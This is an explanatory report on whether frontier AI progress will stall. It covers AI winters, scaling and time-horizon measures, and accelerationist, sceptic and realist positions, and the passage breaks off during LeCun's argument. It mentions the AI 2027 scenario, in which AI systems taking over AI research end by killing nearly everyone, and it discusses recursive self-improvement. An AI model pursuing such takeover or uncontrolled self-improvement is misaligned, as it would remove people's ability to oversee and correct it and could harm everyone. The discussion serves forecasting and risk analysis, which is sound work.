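# Will frontier AI progress stall? The accelerationist, hype-sceptic and realist positions

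## What a stall, an AI winter and an AI fall are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier models have improved quickly for several years, and people who follow the field disagree about what comes next. Some expect progress to speed up as AI systems take over part of AI research. Others think current methods cannot deliver what their promoters claim. A third group expects the models to keep improving while the economy changes slowly.

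In the autumn of 2026, each group could find support for its position in the news. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October, up nearly 19% on the year, according to UA.News' *US Nasdaq loses yearly gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. By 20 November it had lost the whole gain. That same week, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, *AI #195* (2026), that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for general ability. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models led the index.

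The two facts are compatible. Agence France-Presse, in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), attributed the fall to midterm elections with many local votes to restrict data centres, upheaval at the top of the chipmaker Nvidia, and debts that had grown faster than profits. None of these reasons concerns whether models were still improving. "Is AI stalling?" can be a question about what models can do, what investors will pay, how much firms use the models, or what developers have decided to do, and answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

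### Five events that people confuse

A stall is a lasting halt, or near halt, in the improvement of what frontier models can do. One disappointing release is not enough. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) recalls that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, together with an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending, prompted talk of bubbles and winters. By October 2026, at least four models had comfortably passed GPT-5 in the standings that Mantell and Stewart (2026) published in *The Epoch Brief*. A stall could happen without an AI winter or an AI fall. If no future model did better than today's, firms could still spend ten years fitting the existing ones into their work, and the companies that sell them might earn more because they could stop paying for ever larger training runs.

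In a slowdown, models keep improving, but at a lower rate. Suppose the length of task a model can handle has been doubling every four months, and the doubling time then stretches to a year. Over three years, that length would grow by a factor of 8 instead of 512. This would be a drastic slowdown but far from a stall, and it need not trouble investors if the models were already good enough to sell.

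A financial crash is a steep fall in what investors will pay for AI companies. The sell-off of November 2026 was steep enough to show that prices and capabilities can part: Google brought out three Gemini 4 models within a month, as UA.News relates, while AI shares were sliding. (Part of the loss was soon made good. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026) has the Nasdaq back at 6.2% above its level at the start of the year.)

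Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people, and it can lag far behind what the technology does in tests. Hong gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch would set for an employee, including the two that lead the index. Mantell and Stewart describe an October trial on 11 such tasks that had ended the same way. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but an employer who gets such a result has little reason to give the job to a model, however fast index scores rise.

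Finally, companies or governments can choose to hold back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for something like this in two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The second sets out what AI legislation should contain, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #197* (2026). A pause would produce the same flat line on a chart of scores as a stall, but the methods might still be working as well as ever, and progress could resume when the people who had stopped it changed their minds.

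An AI winter is a period in which people lose interest in AI and cut funding and jobs because it has not met their expectations. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has added the term "AI fall", with "fall" meaning autumn rather than a crash, for a period in which innovation continues but the returns go to a few providers and trust declines.

### The two AI winters

AI has been through two winters, and large promises preceded both. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects some of the early ones. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A few years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

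Governments funded much of this research and eventually reviewed its results. In 1966 an American report known as ALPAC was critical of machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised", a line that Wilson (2025) quotes in *NLP Meets the World* from a later account by the computer scientist James Hendler. A study for the US Department of Defense was just as negative, and both countries cut their support. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) write in *A Brief History of AI* that DARPA, the American military research agency, had funded AI lavishly in the 1960s but now wanted timelines and deliverables for each proposal. They say this winter lasted until the 1980s.

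The disappointment had technical causes too. Programs of the 1960s solved toy problems, such as arranging coloured blocks on a table, and researchers commonly assumed that faster hardware and more memory would let them solve real ones. But the theory of computational complexity showed that for many problems the number of steps grows so quickly with size that no plausible computer could solve large cases. Minsky and Seymour Papert had also shown, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, how little the simplest neural networks could do, since a network with a single layer cannot even compute "one or the other but not both".

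Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used about 600 rules to diagnose blood infections. According to Toosi and colleagues, it performed as well as the experts and clearly better than medical interns. R1, which configured customers' computer orders, brought its owner $40 million in about four years. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade, and the Japanese government committed more than $1.3 billion to a ten-year plan.

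Some who remembered the 1970s were uneasy. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to imagine that five years later autonomous vehicles had failed, every start-up had closed, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". He called this the "AI Winter". Roger Schank and Minsky also warned that year that enthusiasm had outrun results and disappointment would follow.

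It took about the five years McDermott had allowed. Expert systems proved brittle. They failed on cases their rules did not cover, because the specialists who supplied the rules had relied on common sense that nobody had written down. The hardware business suffered early. Many of the programs ran on Lisp machines, costly computers built for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

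Hendler, looking back in 2008, named three conditions for the winter of the 1980s, which Wilson sets out:

- The US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, and since approved projects ran their course, the effect took five to ten years to arrive.
- The field had lost credit for its successes. Expert systems worked in industry, but AI researchers "disowned" them and turned to subjects where they had less to show.
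- Hardware for AI had become so much cheaper and easier to own that it upset the established order of power within research.

Hendler's account differs somewhat from Mitchell's, which blames promises that the technology could not keep. If Hendler is right, an old budget decision and a fall in the price of computers partly caused the winter, and some kind of winter might have come even if the field had promised less. Wilson thinks that judging whether Hendler's conditions hold today is too subjective for a firm answer. One difference that looks clear is that much of the money at risk in 2026 comes from shareholders and lenders, who can withdraw far faster than a research agency with grants already running.

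Neither winter stopped the research. MYCIN dates from the middle of the first, and the neocognitron, an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks, from 1980. During the second, many groups returned to backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors, which developers still use to train frontier models. Machine learning grew through the 1990s and 2000s while its practitioners avoided the discredited name "artificial intelligence". Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave the term off her job applications. In both winters, funding fell after the promises had failed, and nobody can say how much sooner deep learning would have arrived had the money stayed.

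### How models improve and how people measure it

Training is the process that makes a model. The developer feeds data into a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to a target. There may be hundreds of billions of these numbers. At first the target is usually the next fragment of a text. In later stages it can be an answer that passes a test or that a human judge prefers.

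Scaling means improving models by training or running them with more computing power and data. Researchers in the 1960s also hoped that bigger machines would be enough, but they had no measured curve to go by. Today's developers do. The error a model makes in predicting text has followed, over a very wide range, a rule of roughly this form:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's prediction error, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same fraction. Each such step also requires about ten times as much computing as the one before, so optimists and pessimists can both find support in the rule. The rule does not predict how much more useful the model becomes as its error falls.

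Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A model that works through many intermediate steps before it replies uses more of it and often gets harder questions right. Developers therefore have a second way to improve performance, but they must use the extra compute again for every question.

Two measures of progress come up constantly. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the chance of success is

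P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes. The figure means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses this by linking benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. Using statistics similar to those of school examinations, the method estimates each model's ability C and each benchmark's difficulty D together from all the results. It assumes that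 the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C−D))), where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The scale has no natural zero, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) records. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a later revision that gives better-founded margins of uncertainty.

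Epoch holds that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y being the vertical axis of a progress chart), disputes that any benchmark can support such a claim. It argues that scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, and so cannot show whether AI is accelerating or "hitting the wall". This is a good objection to confident claims of a slowdown. Under the formula above, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95%, and a different formula would weigh them differently. The objection is much weaker against efforts to detect a stall, because in a stall new models would stop outranking old ones, and a ranking is enough to show that. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also found that estimated capabilities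 rose in a straight line over the years. Its method uses no information about dates or computing power, so the trend was at least not put in by hand.

### The three camps

In this report, an accelerationist is someone who predicts that progress will continue or speed up. The prediction rests largely on the research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Some people also call themselves accelerationists because they want AI to advance as fast as possible. The prediction and the wish often don't go together. Mowshowitz thinks AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, though it might not, and he regards trying to build superintelligence under present conditions as close to insane. Marc Andreessen, an investor who called a 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, is an accelerationist in the second sense.

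A hype-sceptic thinks that people claim more for current AI methods than those methods can deliver. Mitchell, a careful hype-sceptic, argued in 2021 that deep-learning systems often learn shortcuts and then fail in unfamiliar situations. Shortcuts are statistical associations that give the right answer on the test for the wrong reason. She also warned against what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, which is to count every narrow success as progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart likened it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. A hype-sceptic can accept all this without predicting a stall next year, and Mitchell granted that the field "continually advances in relatively narrow areas". Her examples predate ChatGPT, so the argument now needs new ones.

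A realist expects capabilities to keep improving but their economic and social effects to come slowly and unevenly. Many economists lean this way because they class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through the whole economy. Such technologies bring benefits only as firms reorganise around them. "Realist" is a less settled label than "accelerationist" or "hype-sceptic". A half-joking list from Cambridge Judge Business School has AI bulls, AI bears, a "Marcusian Sceptic" (after the psychologist Gary Marcus) who has been waiting for the bubble to burst, and a "gradualist". The gradualist is the closest of these to a realist.

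The camps sort views, and many people would fall into different camps on different questions. Someone can consistently think that AI will transform research inside the laboratories within three years but take twenty to transform hospitals. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, has told readers not to believe the AI hype, which makes him a sceptic, yet a realist would cite his modest ten-year estimate of AI's effect on the economy.

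### Transformationalists and skeptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate differently, first by whether a person thinks AI will transform society and then by their attitude to uncertainty. Strong transformationalists, among whom Fisher and Severini place the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Sam Altman of OpenAI, think the transformation is inevitable. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics are also willing to make long-run technology forecasts, but they use different curves and predict less dramatic change. Strong skeptics, among whom Fisher and Severini place Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

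On this account, the sides disagree on three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological growth will take. On the third question, Fisher and Severini imagine a race between bottlenecks and innovations. The result is stagnation if bottlenecks multiply faster, a steady state if the two keep pace, and a singularity, meaning runaway growth, if innovations win.

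Their scheme distinguishes people by how sure they are, which the three camps do not. A person who gives continued fast progress a 60% chance and a person who thinks it is destiny both count as accelerationists here, though they should behave very differently. But the scheme has no obvious place for the realist, who accepts that scores are rising but doubts that the consequences will come quickly. Its "stagnation" also covers both the making of innovations and their spread, so it doesn't separate a stall from slow diffusion. Fisher and Severini also hold that their questions are not open to scientific proof. That seems right about the destiny of technology over centuries but too strong for the next few years. People can check whether new models outrank old ones without first deciding whether a machine can be intelligent.

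The shape of growth is the hardest of the three to identify while growth is still under way. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, in which each technology levels off but a steeper one takes over. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks Kurzweil is looking at the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. The two curves look alike halfway up. Forecasters on both sides have a poor record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, working from the growth of coal output, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

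## The accelerationist case that progress will continue and speed up

The lower half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so accelerationists need more than past growth to show that progress will continue. They argue that the trend has so far continued despite every claim that it was ending, that developers have found new sources of gains as old ones weakened, and that AI now speeds up the research that improves it. The claim about research matters most because, if it is true, extrapolating the past trend underestimates future progress. Outsiders had little way to check it until November 2026, when METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

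### Predictions of a wall

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models' abilities have risen smoothly, even though people decide every few months either that AI is hitting a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything. He thought AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next on its own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026. Later that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

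Anthropic made a similar argument in *When AI builds itself* in June and backed it with test results. In one test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, the best systems did so well that the test was no longer useful for comparing them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sketched three futures, and in one of them progress stalls because the curves turn out to be S-curves or because energy and chips run short. The company thought this unlikely because no flattening was visible.

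The lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence by itself that progress will continue, because an S-curve shows little flattening until its steepest stretch is over. The record of failed predictions is somewhat stronger evidence. People who predicted an AI winter after GPT-5, for example, were wrong about the models, so anyone who claims today that progress has hit a wall deserves a little less trust. But we can't infer from that record how much longer the trend will last, because trends that eventually end also continue for a long time first.

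### Wanting acceleration and fearing it

The people who make this forecast don't agree on whether it is good news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. In one of its two endings the AI systems kill nearly everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that AI research is running several months ahead of the Kokotajlo group's scenario and thinks an outcome that fast would probably kill everyone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

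Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with Amodei when he called for a slowdown in September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI backed the call, but also says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a model that can advance deep learning and safety research.

The forecast is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. Amodei made his case while his company was preparing to go public, but Hinton and Kokotajlo have no model to sell and would be relieved to be wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they all rely on the same charts and on what a few companies disclose.

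### How one source of gains replaces another

People often predict a stall because a particular method is yielding smaller gains, and accelerationists reply that developers change methods. For several years developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. By late 2024 many people were saying that this helped less than it used to. But OpenAI had already released o1 that September. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the right ones. o1's results also improved when it used more computing power to answer a question. Developers therefore had two new ways to use computing power at about the time larger training runs began to disappoint.

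How far can one source make up for another? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, supply the figures for a rough answer. They let a model's capability depend on the product A·T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If A triples, developers can reach the same capability with a third of the computing. From earlier estimates they take it that A triples each year and that T grows four- to fivefold. On Epoch's index, capability rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(A·T). If T grows 4.5-fold, a year of progress therefore brings

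6.5 × ln(3 × 4.5) ≈ 17 points.

GPT-5 came about fourteen months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stands 20 points above it, so the formula gives roughly the right pace.

If training compute stops growing while efficiency still triples every year, the gain drops to 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points a year, which is a severe slowdown but not a stall. To get back to 17 points, researchers would have to raise efficiency 13.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 2.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

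The calculation favours the accelerationists because it assumes that efficiency keeps rising after compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so a freeze in compute might slow algorithmic progress too. The substitution argument is also hard to refute. If whatever works next counts as a continuation of the trend, only a complete halt could disprove it, and a few successful substitutions do not guarantee another. Still, evidence that one method is producing smaller gains is not enough to show that progress will stop.

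### From twelve hours to a working month

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8.

The post *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of the doubling time as seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, and reports that a 2026 update confirmed a much faster trend since 2024. If the doubling time is four months, which is close to recent estimates, 3.8 doublings take about 15 months and end in about May 2027. If it is seven months, they take nearly 27 months and end in about April 2028. Even this large difference in pace moves the date by less than a year, which is why accelerationists who disagree about the trend often make similar predictions about the near future.

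The calculation assumes a fixed doubling time, so it leaves out both a research feedback loop that would shorten that time and any shortage that would lengthen it. It also assumes that METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable results, are a fair sample of work. And it extrapolates far beyond the measured range. A month of work is ten times the 16 hours that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. METR could say only that the model managed "at least" 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

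The forecast date also depends heavily on the success rate required. The forecast that AI will do a month's work by May 2027 assumes only 50% success. A model with a horizon of 167 hours would fail half the time on month-long tasks, and an employer may not discover a failure until the month is over. Under METR's formula, a model with horizon h reaches 80% success only on tasks of length h·4^(−1/k), where k is the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, an illustrative value, that is a quarter of the horizon, or about 42 hours. The horizon would then have to double twice more for 80% success on month-long tasks. Even if every doubling arrives on time, that moves the date from May 2027 to about January 2028 at the fast pace, and to the middle of 2029 at the slow one.

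### A simple model of the research feedback loop

The extrapolation treats progress as something that simply happens at a given pace. Economists who study the feedback loop ask what sets the pace. A simple version of their model has two quantities. S is software quality, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing, and R is research effort. The growth rate of S is

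g = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the payoff from extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about half. The exponent β captures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software gets better. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless effort rises to make up for it.

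While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips. If R rises in proportion to S, the formula becomes

g = c′·S^(λ−β)

with c′ another constant, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as S rises. If it is below 1, growth fades. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, ten doublings of S raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^(10 × 0.1), so it doubles. With λ = 0.35 the factor is 2^(−1.5), and growth falls to about 35% of its starting rate.

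These values are illustrative. If the first doubling takes a year, the accelerating case completes ten doublings in about seven and a half years, and the fading case in about seventeen. Neither is a stall, since the software is a thousand times better after ten doublings. Crossing the threshold by a small margin also does not produce an explosion overnight. For the next few years, the starting speed may matter as much as whether the loop is "self-sustaining", which some people debate as if it were the only question that mattered.

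Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. If S has grown at a roughly steady rate, the gains from growing effort must have offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which puts their central estimate of λ/β at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the border.

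The ratio could easily lie on either side of the threshold. One estimate they collect has efficiency in the initial training of frontier models growing 2.5-fold a year, and another has it growing tenfold when all the later stages of development are included. If effort tripled, the ratio would be about 0.8 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. The growth in effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same efficiency gains imply a lower return.

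### The September estimate of the loop's strength

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the return on research by how much research effort rises with capability and by how much capability rises with efficiency. The loop sustains an acceleration without added people or chips only if the product exceeds 1. They put the return at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5 index points, as before. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

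Cunningham and colleagues estimate from companies' reports about their engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own). At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points, rather than the five it would take at 15% a point. The product of the three terms is about 0.6, so in September 2026 the loop was adding to progress but was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

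*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the self-improvement loop. A discovery helps research only after developers have trained it into a model and researchers have started using that model, and some of the gain may be lost in the process. A strong loop with a long delay can therefore look weak for a while. The delay may be short at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased models whose training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If researchers used each model to help develop its successors, the loop could repeat several times a year.

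### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed public count. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree whose lowest level has 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people supervise.

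Claude "led" (AL4) about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work in August. None of the work reached AL5. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company published the figure with other measures of the pace of development.

A model from the same family rated Claude's contribution, which is a reason for caution. Even if the rating is fair, the 26% measures Claude's share of the work rather than the gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody has sped up limit the total speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from inside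 Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review of it became the constraint.

Counts of output have the same weakness. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his co-author Favaro reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. More code does not necessarily mean better research, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

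In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers' median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across several versions of the question. They estimated a larger gain in speed, 3 times, because people also use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubted that the size of the estimates was accurate, though the upward direction is clear enough.

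Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report to assess the danger from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, which is close to what METR then found.

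### METR's findings inside Anthropic

In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A company trying to exaggerate the power of its product would be unlikely to round down. Anthropic may have had other reasons to be cautious, since its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has already crossed, according to Mowshowitz.

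METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

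METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It based the estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

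METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. On that guess, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast. Other factors probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Anthropic credited human work for the jump in scores that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

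The result surprised some people who follow the question closely. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise counts in METR's favour, since its staff were not just confirming what they expected.

The estimate still covers only one company, and it varies a good deal with the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*,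 also mention disagreements within METR's team.

Readers cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The reason for the redactions is respectable, but they force readers to trust Anthropic, and an evaluator that saw the data on Anthropic's terms, for the best evidence of the feedback loop.

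### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

One objection is that an acceleration this large should be visible from outside the labs. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend appears once unreleased models are included. A sceptic who accepts only results that anyone can reproduce can therefore fairly say that nobody has yet shown an acceleration. That position will be hard to defend if models as strong as the ones METR saw are released and match the scores METR reports.

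The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either the staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or something other than their own work limits the pace of improvement.

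Scarce compute for experiments is the most likely limit. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however quickly they write the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its products. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the project finishes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. If scarce compute explains the gap, most of the gain has already arrived, because even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

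The split into halves is hypothetical, and METR's findings count against so strict a limit. Its staff saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing it well, or by learning from small runs what others learn from large ones. The main question is whether labour can replace compute in this way, and the published evidence does not settle it. Cunningham and colleagues call one attempt to estimate this from price changes inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips, then compare the results. This experiment would be expensive but more useful than another survey.

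Even a real acceleration might be limited to certain kinds of work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade, and METR acknowledged that progress on messier work may have sped up less. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop depends only on the first group, so AI could become excellent at making AI more efficient while changing little in hospitals and law firms.

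The speed-up might also be temporary. AI helps most with the parts of research where anyone can quickly check whether a change worked, such as making code run faster on a chip. Some of these parts have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve hold back the rest. Seeing two years of progress in one year would therefore not show whether the acceleration will last.

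Accelerationists can reply that companies will overcome a chip shortage by spending more. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop and say it is clearly under way. But they note that outside investment, rather than revenue, funds much of AI companies' spending, so for now the loop depends on investors continuing to believe in it.

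## The hype-sceptic case that current methods are oversold

Hype-sceptics think those investors are wrong about the technology, though not all for the same reason. Yann LeCun, who built an early and influential kind of image-recognition network in the late 1980s, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks they reason too unreliably. Other sceptics distrust the test scores, the field's forecasting record or the motives of the people selling AI. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. The complaints about reliability and testing remain strong, but the conclusion many people drew in August 2025, that AI might not get much better, has not held up well.

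### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. After twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI, a company that works on what he calls world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of actions.

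He supports this with a sum, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is almost all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes a token, that comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second pass along the optic nerve:

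16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

A small child has seen about as much raw data as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

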